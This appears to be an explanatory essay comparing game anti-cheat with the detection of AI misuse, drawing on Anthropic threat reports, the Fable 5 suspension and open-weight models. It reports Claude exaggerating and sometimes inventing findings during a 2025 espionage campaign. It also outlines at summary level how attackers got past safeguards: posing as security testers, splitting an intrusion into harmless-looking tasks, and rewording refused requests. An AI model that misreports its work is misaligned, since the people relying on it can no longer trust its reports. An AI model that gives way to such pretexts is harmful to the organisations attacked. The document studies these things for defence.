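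Anthropic has also started a programme through which security researchers can report new ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports. To decide which reports are urgent, it is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much further it takes an attacker than tools that are already available, including weaker models.
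- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody can find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion because many other models could do the same work. A scale like this would have given the company and the government a more precise basis for their argument in June. EA counts failing cheats without weighting them in this way.

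#### A pause that nobody ordered

In November 2026, Anthropic held back models on its own initiative. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found weren't yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage but treats the pause and a separate six-week delay as the same event. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the six-week delay applies to the first main stage of training for Anthropic's next model. Anthropic wanted that time mainly to protect the model from theft and to make it behave more reliably as intended.

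A game studio could also postpone a release because its anti-cheat was weak, but it would give up sales to prevent some spoiled matches. It usually makes more sense to release the game and improve the anti-cheat afterwards. Anthropic judged that it couldn't do the same with its strongest models.

### The same request from an attacker and a defender

A game company that proves a player used an aimbot has proved that the player cheated, but an AI company can know exactly what a customer asked and still not know whether it was misuse. For example, a bank's security team and a thief both want to know which flaws in the bank's software can be exploited.

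The suspension of Fable 5 turned this into a public dispute. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes what defenders had achieved with Anthropic's models. Mozilla used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. The internet company Cloudflare tried the same model on code from critical parts of its systems. The model could combine several minor flaws into a more serious one and write code to test whether they were exploitable.

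Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access would slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals use them. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, agreed, saying banks and other critical services should scan their own systems with the best AI available. He also thought the government had wanted to block everyone, Americans included, and had used export controls because they were the legal tool it had.

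The administration was trying to keep powerful models away from hostile users, who would want the same work done that helped Mozilla. Code that tests whether a flaw is exploitable may already be a good part of an attack. Mozilla and Cloudflare also used a version of Mythos, not Fable. Their results are a strong argument for giving the best models to defenders Anthropic has vetted, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from those vetted defenders, and the experts had good reason to object to that. The government restored access for some American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the rest of the controls.

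Verified access is an imperfect compromise because attackers pose as defenders. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. A provider can ask for better proof, but even good proof may not be enough, because the same person can be both an attacker and a defender. A criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A provider that checked only the bounty payments would have taken this person for a successful security researcher.

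The problem also arises outside security work. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to promote shops and brands. Two Iranian surveillance units used Claude to help with their software. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many requests to build the tools. Those requests probably looked like ordinary programming. One tool, disguised as a browser extension for prayer times, collected people's identities from social networks.

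Abusers can also reword a request and still get what they want. When Claude refused to help a firm that was selling election manipulation in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same goal. A cheat developer can't change how an aimbot moves the mouse by describing it differently.

All this makes detection much harder, and a better classifier can solve only part of the problem because the request often lacks the information needed to identify misuse. The customer's next actions may reveal more. If an AI agent finds a flaw and then copies a company's customer database, the provider has a much better reason to act than if the agent had only found the flaw.

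### Victims who never see the conversation

A player killed by a suspicious shot can report the shooter within seconds, but someone who receives a fraudulent email usually doesn't know whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which company's model.

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account, so they had no reason to report it.

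#### How Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and no copy had the whole plan.

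Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided what to steal.

The attackers' claim to be doing defensive testing worked for a while, but the attack lasted long enough to trigger detection in mid-September 2025. At the attack's peak, Claude received several requests a second, which no one could have sent by hand. Automation exposes farming bots in games in much the same way.

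Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It also had to notify the affected organisations, whereas in a game the victims report the cheater to the company.

#### Who found the influence campaigns

The September 2026 report gives the source of the lead for nine influence campaigns. Anthropic credits its own detection systems or investigations for seven of them. OpenAI supplied the lead for the Kenyan case after finding a banned operator back on its service. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, supplied the remaining lead, which was to a Russian operation that ran through a radio station in the Central African Republic. None of the leads came from someone a campaign had tried to deceive.

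Anthropic can report only the campaigns that somebody found, so these numbers don't mean that it finds seven in nine of all campaigns by itself. In a game, a report about a player the detector ignored may reveal a gap in the detector. An AI company gets few reports like that because the victims aren't present in the conversation, so it depends on other companies, journalists and researchers to notice what it missed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among the places its leads come from.

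An AI company does have one advantage here, because it can watch the preparations. A social media company usually discovers a campaign after the posts appear, and a game company never sees a cheat developer at work. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency and banned the agency's account before the sites had built a real audience, although they had already published at least 8,913 articles.

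People also tell a chatbot things that no cheater would tell a game company. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their internet connections, then told the chatbot their employers and job titles. A man in Bangladesh called his program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that nobody knew the news was fake. So a case of AI misuse can be easier to prove than a case of cheating, even though an AI company has more trouble learning of the cases it has missed.

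### Models that no provider can watch

To spoil a ranked match, a cheater has to connect to the game company's servers. AI misuse does its harm outside the AI company's servers, in a victim's network or inbox, and someone can carry it out with any sufficiently capable model.

The provider of a hosted model can refuse any request, but the developer of an open-weight model can't even withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off within hours, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

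How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. As of December 2026, the best ones are Chinese and some months behind the best hosted models. The gap varies by task, and for some tasks there is none. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report, and Moonshot has released the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. The flaws were easy to identify, though, so the result doesn't show how close such models are on the hardest attacks.

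#### What a lead of a few months is worth

If the gap for some dangerous ability is six months, perfect detection on hosted models would keep that ability from criminals for about six months, until they could download a model that had it. The delay helps only if defenders use it. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, so someone who gets an equally capable open-weight model next year won't find those flaws in an up-to-date copy. But a hospital that never updates its software gains nothing from the delay.

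This also strengthens the defenders' side of the Fable dispute. If attackers will get the ability anyway, withholding it from defenders too wastes the extra time that detection provides.

When an open-weight model can already do what an abuser wants, detecting misuse on a hosted model may only lead the abuser to switch to the open-weight one. Strict safeguards can also drive away honest customers. Stokel-Walker warns that companies outside the United States might turn to weaker tools, Chinese rivals or workarounds that are harder to monitor.

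Even so, abusers seem to want hosted models. Apart from one distillation case, everyone in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Many worked hard to get access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. People don't usually work that hard for something they could download. They may have wanted better answers, but a stolen access key also gives the thief free computing power and makes the activity look like the key owner's, so the thefts don't prove that open-weight models were inadequate.

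A case from Mali shows how the two kinds of model can be used together. A consultant used Claude to design and write a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers and uses a local model to write reports on the owner of any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work but left the system running. To prevent this, Anthropic would have had to detect the project while the consultant was still building the system.

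Distillation could shorten any delay that detection provides. If a company copies a hosted model's abilities and releases the result as an open-weight model, everyone else gets those abilities sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the September report again names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies accused of copying. Catching companies that do this could therefore protect the value of every other safeguard on the hosted model.

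### Can detectors keep up with states and criminals?

Most people who buy a game cheat couldn't write one. They pay a seller, complain when it stops working and stop buying if the price gets too high. Anthropic's September report is about state-sponsored hackers, organised criminals, spyware companies and government propaganda offices. These groups have more money and patience than a cheater, and many have little to fear from a lawsuit.

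Skill no longer separates these groups as clearly as it did. One French-speaking activist used stolen access keys and AI agents against 42 European political organisations, media outlets and companies, and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. So an investigator can't assume that a government is behind a sophisticated attack.

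The activist got those skills from the AI company's own product, much as a weak player gets good aim from a cheat. But Activision can't rewrite a cheat that EngineOwning sells, whereas Anthropic can retrain Claude to refuse or put a classifier in front of it.

Sometimes an AI model's own faults hinder an attacker. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported. Such faults will probably hinder attackers less as models improve.

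#### AI on both sides

A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware after each detection, which automated part of the contest between malware and antivirus software. Responding to a new detection used to take an attacker days of work. Anthropic now thinks a capable attacker might get around new detections faster than defenders can write them.

Cheat developers could presumably do the same with signature scans, since they too can run the anti-cheat on their own machines. It should be harder with a hosted model's classifier. An attacker can install an antivirus program and test against it in private, but every test of the classifier goes to the provider, which can learn from it and close the account. This is another advantage of not running detectors on the user's computer.

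Detectors improve with AI too. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were much better at recognising misuse in their own conversations. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to sort through the data from the 2025 campaign. The company trained, tested and released Fable 5's new classifier in less than three weeks, though it already knew which technique the classifier had to block.
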